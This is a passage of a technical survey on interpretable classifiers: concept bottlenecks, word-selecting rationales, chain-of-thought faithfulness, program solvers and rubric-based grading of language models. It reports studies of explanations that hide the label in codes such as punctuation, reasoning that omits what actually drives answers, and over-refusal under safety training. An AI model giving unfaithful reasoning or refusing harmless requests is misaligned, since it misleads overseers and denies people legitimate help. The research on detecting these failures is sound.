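Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, turned the explanation into a theorem. Let z have d features, let A consist of k rows of random numbers, and let w · z + b be any linear classifier on the features. The best weighted sum of the k random scores imitates that classifier with an average squared error of at most

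v (1 − k/d) |w|² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

where v is the largest variance of z in any direction. The bound falls steadily as random concepts are added, and once there are as many concepts as features, the imitation is perfect.

Tapli and colleagues describe the same weakness as a "linearity problem". Because W(Az) = (WA)z, a single matrix could replace both steps. Their linear bottleneck correctly classified more than 85% of images of 100 kinds of object, whether its concepts were random strings such as "yeoxs" or terms from Roman law. Their conclusion that such models bypass the concepts entirely is too strong, because the choice of A limits which merged matrices are possible when there are fewer concepts than features, or few weights per class. Oikarinen and colleagues' bird classifier had 211 concepts and 512 features, so its concepts restricted it.

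Tapli and colleagues addressed this by putting a nonlinear layer in the first step, so that the two steps no longer merge. Accuracy with random strings then fell about 25 percentage points below accuracy with relevant concepts, but it was still roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. In principle, the second step could still ignore the names. The first step learns to imitate a vision-language model's scores, and even for random strings these scores are weighted sums of the entries in that model's image vector. If the first step imitated enough of them perfectly, it would pass on the whole vector.

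They also propose a way to compare lists of concepts before training. For each image, the program takes the 100 highest concept scores, converts them into probabilities and computes their entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out. The highest possible value is log 100 = 4.61.

| Concepts | Objects | Birds | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.08 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.51 |
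| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.57 |

The measure clearly separates relevant concepts from nonsense ones for objects and scenes. For birds the gap is small, even though people had chosen the attributes used as relevant concepts. A low entropy shows only that the vision-language model responds selectively to the concept names, and it could do so even while applying them to the wrong images.

### Limiting the number of concepts per label

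Random concepts work only in large numbers, so Srivastava and colleagues proposed counting and limiting the concepts used to predict each label. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of nonzero weights per class. The table compares classifiers with an NEC of 5, all using CLIP features.

| Correct labels (%) | 10 kinds of object | 100 kinds of object | ImageNet | Birds |
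|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 67.6 | 29.5 | 18.0 | 25.4 |
| LaBo | 78.7 | 44.8 | 24.3 | 42.0 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 84.1 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 31.4 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6 | 65.7 | 59.7 | 60.4 |

One result from Srivastava and colleagues counts against their view that accuracy under this limit is a sign that the concepts carry meaning. When the features came from a network already trained to recognise the 200 bird species, random concepts gave 68.9% accuracy at an NEC of 5, compared with 53.5% for the label-free bottleneck and 75.8% for VLG-CBM. Such features already separate the species, so a few random sums of them are enough for each one. The limit also applies to each class separately, so 200 species with five concepts each can together use all 512 random concepts.

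The limit does allow an explanation to be both short and complete. People often look only at the five concepts with the largest weights. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all the other weights and measured what share of bird labels changed. For LaBo, 81.4% changed. For the label-free bottleneck, 49.2% changed, so a list of five concepts would have misrepresented the reasons for about half of its labels. For VLG-CBM, which had few other weights to delete, 0.12% changed.

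VLG-CBM gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects matching a text description and draws a box around each one. The first step learns from the resulting yes/no labels. The method excludes concepts that can't be boxed, such as "loud music". Grounding DINO searches each image only for the concepts listed for that image's correct class. If a species' list doesn't mention a yellow breast, the training data record a yellow breast as absent even in photographs that show it. The labels therefore partly encode the species, much as the majority vote did in the human annotations.

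### Whether the names are true

In all these classifiers, anyone can read the weights that turn h into a label. The explanatory hypothesis is that a high score for "red head" means the bird has a red head, and the builders of a label-free bottleneck rely on CLIP to make this true. If it is false, the label still follows from h, but the score is not evidence that the bird has a red head. The random words are the extreme case, since their scores produce correct labels without describing anything.

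Oikarinen and colleagues tested the names by showing crowd workers the ten ImageNet photographs with the highest score for each of 4,505 concepts. Workers agreed that the name fitted the photographs in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for neurons of the original network, which an automatic tool had named. However, the ten highest-scoring of 50,000 photographs are favourable cases, and most labels depend on less extreme scores.

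Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared machine-made concept labels with correct annotations. They gave every method the annotators' list of concepts so that the labels could be compared. On bird photographs, Grounding DINO's labels had a precision of 0.97 (the share of reported concepts that were present) and a recall of 0.90 (the share of present concepts that were reported). CLIP's scores were 0.53 and 0.58. On photographs of celebrities, no model exceeded 0.7 on either measure. On computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, CLIP's precision was 0.32 and Grounding DINO's was 0.18, perhaps because the models had been trained on few such images.

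They then trained bottlenecks on these labels. In each table cell, the first number is the F1 score for the class labels (1 is perfect), and the second measures how well the concept scores match the annotations.

| Bottleneck | Is there a red pill in the scene? | Celebrity's gender | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct annotations | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Label-free | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
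| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

Debole and colleagues describe the second number as an AUC, but many of the values are below 0.5, the score for guessing. It seems unlikely that so many classifiers did worse than guessing, so the numbers are safer to use for comparing classifiers than as absolute scores. The label-free bottleneck detected red pills almost perfectly and named birds about as well as the bottleneck with human annotations, although its concept scores were far less accurate on both tasks. VLG-CBM's concepts were good only for the birds, where Grounding DINO's labels had been good.

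Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, combined three qualities in one measure. Sparsity S is the share of concepts that are inactive for an image, precision P is the share of active concepts that are true of it, and A is the accuracy of the labels. Clarity is their harmonic mean,

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A),

which is low whenever any of the three is low. The table shows three classifiers that use the 312 human-chosen bird attributes. In the last two, an additional component selects which attributes count for each photograph.

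| Source of the attribute scores | Species correct | Active attributes per bird | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free bottleneck | 70.1% | 12 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| CLIP, with selection | 76.4% | 14 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Network trained on annotations, with selection | 77.5% | 11 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The last two classifiers are almost equally accurate, but the one with CLIP's scores is right about only two or three of the 14 attributes it reports. The two birds that Panousis and Marcos illustrate have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so picking attributes at random would give a precision of about 0.09. Some of the gap in precision between the classifiers may come from the annotations, because crowd workers overlook attributes and a network trained on their answers learns to overlook the same ones. Panousis and Marcos also acknowledge that the label-free method was designed for longer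 lists of its own concepts.

The selecting component may explain how a classifier can correctly identify the species of three quarters of the birds from mostly false attributes. It uses the whole image to choose attributes, and it learns only from the species labels. It can encode the species through its choice of attributes, as the pixel selectors encode a label through their choice of pixels.

Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the active attributes for 30 photographs and asked whether the classifier had named the bird correctly. People's average trust in a classifier correlated at 0.97 with its Clarity, 0.94 with its precision and −0.47 with its accuracy. The reported significance levels imply that only eight classifiers were compared, which is too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision alone. The study suggests that false attributes make people doubt labels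 that are often right.

Most of this evidence comes from CLIP and other fairly small models, and Debole and colleagues left out larger ones because of their cost. Better models should produce more accurate concept labels, but those labels would still need checking. Checking takes much less work than annotating a whole training set, because a few hundred annotated images are enough to estimate a concept's precision.

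Checking the scores matters most in medicine. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against using their method for specialised images that CLIP handles badly. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a similar method on chest X-rays, with concepts from GPT-4o and scores from a version of CLIP trained on medical images. This makes relevant concept names more likely, but a radiologist would still have to compare the scores with the patients' findings.

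### Concept bottlenecks for text

Text Bottleneck Models, which Ludan and colleagues introduced in 2023, apply the same approach to classifying text. GPT-4 chooses the concepts and scores each text for them, and a weighted sum of these scores alone determines the label. *Concept Layers* (2025) points out that the method relies on GPT-4 both to define and to label the concepts. The method is also expensive, since scoring 560,000 texts for 476 concepts would take about 267 million queries at one query per text and concept.

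Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built the bottleneck into a smaller language model, so the trained classifier doesn't need to query another model. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, and a sentence-embedding model, which converts texts into vectors, scores every training text for each concept. The language model RoBERTa, with an added layer that has one output per concept, then learns to reproduce these scores. The method sets negative outputs to zero and fits a weighted sum with few nonzero weights, so the label depends only on the concept outputs.

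Before training the concept layer, Sun and colleagues "correct" the scores with the help of the class labels:

new score = old score, if it is positive and ChatGPT listed the concept for the text's correct class; otherwise 0.

The table gives the percentage of correct labels with and without this correction. For comparison, the researchers built a bottleneck using concept labels from the language model Llama 3, which labelled only 1,000 texts per collection.

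| Classifier | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, uncorrected | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Bottleneck, corrected | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Bottleneck, labels from Llama 3 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

Sun and colleagues write that even their uncorrected version clearly outperforms the one based on Llama 3, but by their own figures it does so only on news topics. Their bottleneck matches the ordinary network only because of the correction, which works by changing what the concepts mean. For example, a review might praise the food, complain about the waiter and have the label "negative". If "delicious food" is on the list for positive reviews, the correction sets its score to 0, even though the review calls the food delicious. After the correction, every concept with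 a score above zero belongs to the correct class, so the concept layer learns to recognise the class and express it in the names of concepts, which puts the label back inside h.

Sun and colleagues tested the concept names by asking people to rate the texts on which each concept scored highest. The concept and the class usually agree in those texts, so a score that tracked only the class could pass the test. Mixed reviews would be a better test, because the score for "delicious food" should stay high when a reviewer praises the food but gives a negative verdict overall.

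## Text classifiers that see only selected words or a written explanation

People can already read the words of a text, so a text classifier can have a readable intermediate variable without a list of concepts. It can select some of the words and compute the label from those alone. The interpretable variable h is then a fragment of the text, such as "huge tan head, thick lacing" from a beer review. A network can hide extra information in its choice of words, as it can in the decimals of attribute scores.

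The explanatory hypothesis must go beyond the fact that the selected words appear in the review. One possible hypothesis is that they state the reviewer's opinion of the beer's appearance. People can test this without comparing labels, for example by marking the relevant words themselves.

### Training a selector and a predictor together

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a classifier on reviews from a website where people rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. The first step, the selector, processes the whole review and gives each word a probability of selection. The second step, the predictor, receives only the selected words and predicts the rating. Nobody marks any words for training. The two networks learn together by minimising

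cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches),

where a switch is a place at which the text passes from selected to unselected words or back. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ = 2λ₁. Three adjacent words in the middle of a review then cost 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 7λ₁, while three scattered words cost 3λ₁ + 6λ₂ = 15λ₁, so the selector learns to prefer phrases.

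A reviewer who likes a beer's smell usually likes its taste as well, so a selector could predict the rating for one quality from words about another. The researchers therefore trained on reviews in which the ratings for different qualities differed more. They tested the selector on about 1,000 reviews in which people had labeled each sentence by topic. Of the words selected for appearance, 96% came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate, compared with 88% and 65% for a network that selected words by attention. The test is lenient because it counts any word in the right sentence as correct, even an uninformative one.

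### Training the parts separately

A word is either selected or not, so the program can't calculate how the loss would change if it selected a word slightly more. It has to draw random selections and raise the probability of those with lower loss, which makes training unstable. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) trained Lei and colleagues' design several times on one collection of sentences, changing only the random starting point, and the scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

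Their own method, FRESH, avoids the problem by training its parts one after another:

1. A classifier learns to label full texts, and its attention or gradients give every word an importance score.
2. An extractor keeps the words with the highest scores, or the passage of a fixed length with the highest total.
3. A new classifier learns to label the texts from the extracted words alone.

The importance scores come from the kinds of post-hoc method that have a poor record as explanations. The scores may misrepresent the first classifier, but the guarantee still holds because the final classifier receives only the extracted words.

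The table gives the F1 score, averaged over the classes, for the best variant of each method.

| Task (share of words kept) | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
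| Reading comprehension (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH scored one to nine points lower than a classifier given the full text. The largest loss was on single sentences, which average 17 words, so the final classifier received only about three. Film reviews average 728 words, and a third of a review usually contains plenty of opinion.

Jain and colleagues also showed the selected words from 100 texts per task to crowd workers, who guessed each text's label and rated from 1 to 5 how easy the words were to read.

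| Words shown | Film reviews: correct | Readability | Reading comprehension: correct | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 3.8 | 87% | 4.2 |
| Random passage | 84% | 3.8 | 65% | 3.5 |
| Lei and colleagues, passage | 88% | 4.2 | 57% | 3.6 |
| FRESH, passage | 92% | 3.9 | 69% | 3.7 |
| FRESH, separate words | 87% | 3.6 | 65% | 2.5 |

People clearly found passages easier to read than scattered words, but they were nearly as accurate with random passages as with those FRESH selected. On reading comprehension, FRESH's lead was four texts in a hundred, which could be due to chance.

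### A full stop for good reviews and a comma for bad ones

In all these classifiers, two texts with the same selected words get the same label. The unselected words can still affect the label, because the selector processes the whole text and changing an unselected word can change the selection.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a severe failure of this approach. If every review contains at least one comma and one full stop, a selector that has learned to tell good reviews from bad ones can keep just a full stop from each good review and just a comma from each bad one.

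| Review | Selection | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Huge tan head, thick lacing. | . | positive |
| Cloudy yellow, no head. | , | negative |

The predictor needs only the rule "positive if the selection is a full stop". If half the reviews are good, then

P(positive | the review contains a full stop) = 1/2,

P(positive | the selector kept a full stop) = 1.

The punctuation carries no information about the beer until the selector chooses it. The label depends only on the selection, as the intermediary form requires, and replacing the comma with a full stop reverses the label. But the selection doesn't explain the label, because a reader who sees a full stop can't learn what the reviewer liked, and the hypothesis that the selected words state an opinion is false.

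The penalty on long selections favours this code, as with the pixel selectors described earlier. Selecting a single punctuation mark incurs a penalty of at most λ₁ + 2λ₂, while selecting "huge tan head" in the middle of a review incurs 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, and both lead to the same prediction.

Yu and colleagues found a milder case in practice. They trained Lei and colleagues' design on comments about the appearance of beers, with a strict limit on the length of the selected text, and it tended to select colour words such as "yellow". Most of these comments begin with the colour, so a selector can signal the label by selecting some colours only in good reviews and others only in bad ones. In a review that praised a huge head and thick lacing, it selected only "dark-brown/black color". Drinkers may prefer some colours, so the selected words were not necessarily just a code for the label. But the classifier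 was right for only 76.4% of reviews, compared with 82.3% for one that received the full text.

### Looking for codes in trained classifiers

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call a selection of words a "Trojan explanation" if it carries information in a way its readers don't expect. To look for such information, they trained another network to predict a classifier's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. The table shows the percentage of decisions this network predicted correctly.

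| Selector | News topics | Film reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Lei and colleagues | 41.4 | 69.1 | 60.8 |
| FRESH | 35.4 | 54.2 | 58.4 |

The positions of the selected words carry some information about the decision even with FRESH, whose extractor gets no reward for coordinating with the final classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the predictor may not use this information. The positions could also be informative without the extractor encoding the decision in them, since they show how long a text is, and people may put praise and criticism in different places. In a second test, counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and selected words predicted the decisions of Lei and colleagues' classifier on film reviews 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the same counts from the full text.

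A selection can also mislead when its words are sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because "Iran" often occurred in negative reviews, and then passes on only "disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label to positive, although the selector kept neither word. People who rated the selection would find nothing wrong with it, because "disappointed" is real evidence of a negative opinion. They could detect the fault only by changing the unselected words and rerunning both the selector and the classifier.

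Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the predictor first labels the full text and a selector then searches for words from which the same predictor gives the same label. The selector therefore can't influence the label or reduce accuracy. By their calculation, FRESH made 90% more errors on single sentences than a full-text classifier did.

With the order reversed, however, the classifier computes the label from the full text, so the selected words are no longer an intermediary. They support only a general explanation, though a check has confirmed that they would have been enough for the same label.

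### Checking the words left behind

Yu and colleagues keep the intermediary form and add a third network, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. Let L_sel be the predictor's loss on the selected words and L_rest the third network's loss on the remaining ones. Training penalises the selector by

max(0, L_sel − L_rest + δ),

so the penalty disappears only when the remaining words are worse for predicting the label by at least the margin δ. With the punctuation code, the remaining words still include "huge tan head, thick lacing". Both losses are then close to zero, and the selector pays the full penalty δ. If it selects the telling phrases instead, the third network has to guess, L_rest rises to about log 2 = 0.69, and the penalty vanishes for any smaller δ.

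They tested the remedy on comments about appearance, using two selectors. One was Lei and colleagues' selector. The other first predicts the label from the full text, then uses that prediction as an extra input when choosing words, which makes a code especially easy to learn. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Selector | From the selected words | From the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
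| Lei and colleagues | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Lei and colleagues, with the third network | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Predicts the label first | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Predicts the label first, with the third network | 85.3 | 73.6 |

A full-text classifier reached 87.1% accuracy. The selector that predicted the label before choosing words was almost exactly as accurate, but it left nearly all the evidence for the label in the words it didn't select, as would be expected if its selection were a code for the label. Adding the third network lowered accuracy by less than two points and moved much of the evidence into the selection, but the remaining words still predicted the label far better than guessing.

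The remedy can also fail if the selector keeps both the telling phrase and the full stop, but the predictor uses only the full stop. The third network would not detect this, because it checks what the selector leaves out, not what the predictor uses.

### Correlations that selection creates

A selector and predictor can develop a code even if the selector cannot predict the label at first. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that selection can create a misleading correlation even when the data contain none. Suppose there are equal numbers of good and bad reviews, and an untrained selector happens to keep a full stop from 12% of the good ones and 8% of the bad ones. Among reviews with a selected full stop, 12/(12 + 8) = 60% are good. The predictor learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a good review, and training rewards the selector for making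 the difference larger.

In one experiment, researchers trained a selector to keep about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy, and trained a predictor on the resulting fragments. The predictor labelled about 95% of the training reviews correctly. A classifier trained on full texts labelled only about 58% correctly from the same fragments, so the fragments seem to have contained little opinion.

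This experiment does not fully support the argument. The predictor's accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, which suggests that the predictor had mostly memorised fragments instead of learning a stable code. The 58% may also be too low, because the full-text classifier had never been trained on fragments. When Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on a random tenth of the words, it labelled 65.7% of new reviews correctly for appearance. Memorising is still harmful, because training rewards the selector for choosing useless words as long as the predictor can memorise them.

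Liu and colleagues' remedy is to add a second selector, the attacker, which searches each review for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative one. The predictor learns to give both labels a probability of one half whenever it receives the attacker's words, so the first selector can no longer use a full stop to signal the label.

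Some bad reviews contain real praise, and the attacker may find that instead. Let p₁ be the share of good reviews from which the selector picks praise, and p₂ the share of bad reviews from which the attacker picks it. After training, the predictor should give praise a probability of being positive of

(p₁ + p₂/2) / (p₁ + p₂).

This is 0.75 if p₁ = p₂ and higher if praise is rarer in bad reviews, so the predictor still learns that praise indicates a good review.

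In all nine comparisons with Lei and colleagues' design on beer reviews, adding the attacker made the selected words more closely match those that people had marked. On comments about hotel service, the classifier without the attacker labelled 97.5% of reviews correctly, although people considered about two thirds of the words it selected irrelevant. With the attacker, accuracy was 97.0%, and just over half of the selected words were irrelevant. A classifier can therefore be highly accurate even when most of the words it selects are uninformative, and adding the attacker only partly corrected this problem.

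Language models can also select words, but *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) found that a small purpose-built selector did better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On comments about appearance, the selector scored 72.7 out of 100 for agreement with the words people marked, compared with 60.2 for Llama after further training and 15.7 for Llama with two examples in its prompt. This Llama model is old and small by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best models.

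### Reasons in the model's own words

Sometimes no words selected from the text can justify the label. One test question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The question doesn't state that people usually meet friends to have a good time, so an explanation has to add that fact. The interpretable variable is then a newly written text, and there are several ways to connect it to the answer.

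| Design | Input to the step that gives the answer | Does the answer depend on the written text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a reason | The question | No |
| Reasoning, then an answer | The question and the reasoning | No |
| Pipeline of two models | The reason, sometimes with the answer choices | Yes, apart from the choices |
| Program and solver | The program | Yes |

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, compared the first and third designs, using the language model T5. Their model for the first design writes the answer before the reason, so the reason can't have influenced the answer. But they found that the two are related, since answers and reasons got worse at about the same level of input noise. They regard such a relationship as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

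Current language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning h can affect the answer y, but the model still receives the question x, so y = g(h, x) and the question acts as a side channel. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

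Newer models that reason at length give more faithful explanations, but their answers can still depend on information the explanations omit. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three such models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though the test used only one kind of misleading hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found such models more faithful, but not entirely so. In one of its examples, a model gave the same answer to two opposite questions, with a plausible argument each time. Training can make a model rely more on the reasons it receives, as in *PINTO* (2022), but it doesn't guarantee that the label depends on those reasons alone.

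### A second model that receives only the reason

A pipeline removes the side channel by having one model write a reason and a separate model compute the answer from that reason, without access to the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on two sets of common-sense questions, for which the second model also received the answer choices, and on pairs of sentences, where the task is to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

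| Task | Answer only | Answer with a reason | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 90.95 | 90.81 | 89.11 |
| Common sense, three choices | 69.16 | 64.84 | 53.47 |
| Common sense, five choices | 61.75 | 55.61 | 45.45 |

The pipeline, which used two models instead of one, lost little accuracy on sentence pairs but about 16 percentage points on common-sense questions. To find out why, Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the second model reasons written by people. On questions with three choices, its accuracy rose from 53.47% to 84.84%, and a model that also received the question reached 90.42%. Most of the loss therefore came from poor reasons, and a smaller part came from reasons that make sense only alongside the question. With five choices, leaving out the question had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 12 points.

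These figures probably make the written reasons look better than they are, because the people who wrote them knew the correct answers. For one pair of sentences, the reason is that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother". The correct label is "neutral", and a second model could learn to answer "neutral" whenever it sees "does not imply", ignoring the rest of the reason. The first model would then choose the label and encode it in a stock phrase, just as the selector encoded it in a full stop. Wiegreffe and colleagues did not test for this, but they point out that the first model has to implicitly choose an answer before it can write a reason for it.

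### Answers computed by running a program

The second model in such a pipeline is a neural network, so people can't read the rule it applies, even when its only input is readable text. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu et al., 2023) replaces this model with a solver, a conventional program that follows fixed rules. A language model translates the question into code, such as Python, and the solver runs the code to get the answer.

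Take an invented question: a shop buys three boxes of 12 pens and sells 10 pens, so how many are left? The language model might write

pens = 3 × 12

left = pens − 10

and the solver returns 26. If the model had written 3 + 12 in the first line, the answer would be 5. A reader could find the mistake, correct the line and get 26, because the answer depends on nothing except the code.

Lyu and colleagues' model also writes ordinary sentences between the lines of code, such as "How many pens did the shop buy?" These sentences help the reader, but the solver doesn't execute them, so they support only a general explanation. A sentence could describe one calculation while the code performs another. A language model could also still work out the answer internally and write only "left = 26", although a reader can see that such a program contains no reasoning.

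Running a program need not reduce accuracy. Lyu and colleagues report that their method beat ordinary chain-of-thought on nine of ten benchmarks. They used models available in 2023, and current models that reason at length before answering would be harder to beat.

*Logic-LM* (2023), which uses a solver for logic problems, describes the reasoning as faithful as long as the problem is translated correctly. Strictly, if the translation is wrong, the explanation is still faithful to the computation but misrepresents the question.

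These systems tend to fail on accuracy. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, applied to Harry, who read *Walden*. People conclude that Harry gained knowledge, but the solver answers "uncertain" if the translation doesn't state that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that small translation errors can severely affect the result and that the solver's search can grow exponentially with the problem's complexity.

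Some systems reduce translation errors by producing several translations, solving each and taking the most common answer. The interpretable variable is then the whole set of translations, much like the five tissue maps of De Fauw and colleagues, so a reader has more to check. The translation step also stays opaque, because a reader can follow what the code does but not why the language model wrote it. The University of Pennsylvania's project page for the method, *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, lists making the translation interpretable as an open challenge.

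## Grading language-model answers from rubric items

A classifier can also label a language model's answers to open questions. Developers use these labels, or grades, to compare models and as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the highly rewarded kinds more likely. Grading every answer would take people too long, so another language model, the grader, usually does it.

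Many graders use a rubric, a list of yes/no criteria that are each worth some points. The verdicts on the criteria form the interpretable variable h, and arithmetic turns them into the grade y. The sample is the answer being graded, so people can check most verdicts by reading it. Checking some verdicts, such as whether a dose is correct, also requires medical knowledge.

### Points for each criterion

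HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a test of this kind. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, with negative points for faults. As Hisada, Orimo and colleagues explain in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), the grade for one answer is

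grade = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points).

The model's overall score is the average grade, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the rubric has three invented criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +7 | yes |
| Asks when the pain began | +5 | no |
| Recommends a drug without asking about allergies | −6 | yes |

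The grade is (7 − 6)/12, or about 0.08. If a reader finds that the answer did ask about allergies, she can change the third verdict to "no", which removes the 6-point penalty and raises the grade to 7/12, or about 0.58. Two answers with the same verdicts get the same grade, even if their styles differ. The verdicts therefore support an intermediary explanation of the grade.

HealthBench Professional, a later version, also adjusts the grade for the answer's length (*InclusionMed*, 2026). The verdicts and the length together then determine the grade, and anyone can measure the length.

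A grader can still encode the label in h when its verdicts are only yes or no, with no decimals to carry extra information. If it judges all the criteria at once, it may first judge the answer as a whole and then choose verdicts to match, much as a bird classifier may identify the species first and then list its usual attributes. Psychologists call this a halo effect when human raters do it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) cite related effects in language models as a reason to judge each criterion separately in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*.

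### A sum of verdicts or a single score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the first, which they call explicit aggregation, the grader judges each criterion separately and the program computes

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weight wⱼ is 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. In the second, implicit aggregation, the grader reads the question, the answer and the whole rubric, and returns a single score from 1 to 10.

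Only the first reward is computed from an interpretable intermediate variable. In the second, the grader produces no verdicts that could determine the score. The rubric is readable, but it is the same for every answer to a question, so it can't explain why one answer scored 5 and another 8. Asking the grader to write out its reasons first wouldn't make the second reward interpretable in this way, because the grader would still see the answer when choosing the score.

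The researchers used these rewards to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 scientific ones. Larger language models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. During training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

The single score gave the best results overall. Compared with a reward from a grader without a rubric, it improved performance by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a set of multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the single score did better than the sum because fixed weights are hard to tune and can be brittle, whereas a grader that reads the whole rubric can balance the criteria itself. They add that the sum is easier to interpret and control, and leave the choice to developers.

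In another experiment, they trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other conversations from it. Every rubric reward in this table is a single score.

| What the grader received besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
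| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric can therefore improve training even if nobody adds up the scores for its criteria. But in the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that grader accepts.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues for judging criteria separately. When a grader compares two answers on K equally important criteria at once, a difference on one criterion counts for only 1/K of the comparison. The verdict then carries roughly 1/K² as much information about that criterion as a separate judgment would, or a hundredth with ten criteria.

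### Rules added to an ordinary reward

OpenAI had used yes/no criteria in rewards before HealthBench. Language-model training often relies on a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons to give every answer a score, without readable grounds. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, supplemented such a score with propositions about how a model should handle unsafe requests, such as "contains a short apology" and "uses judgmental language". A grader estimates the probability φᵢ that each proposition is true, and the total reward is

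R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where R_rm is the reward model's score. The researchers fitted the weights so that the total would rank good refusals above clumsy ones, and clumsy ones above answers with forbidden content.

Suppose two refusals have the same propositions, which contribute 2.0 to each total, but the reward model gives one an ordinary score of 0.3 and the other 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 3.1, and the propositions can't explain the difference because the ordinary score acts as a side channel.

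The table shows people's judgements of three models trained with different rewards.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

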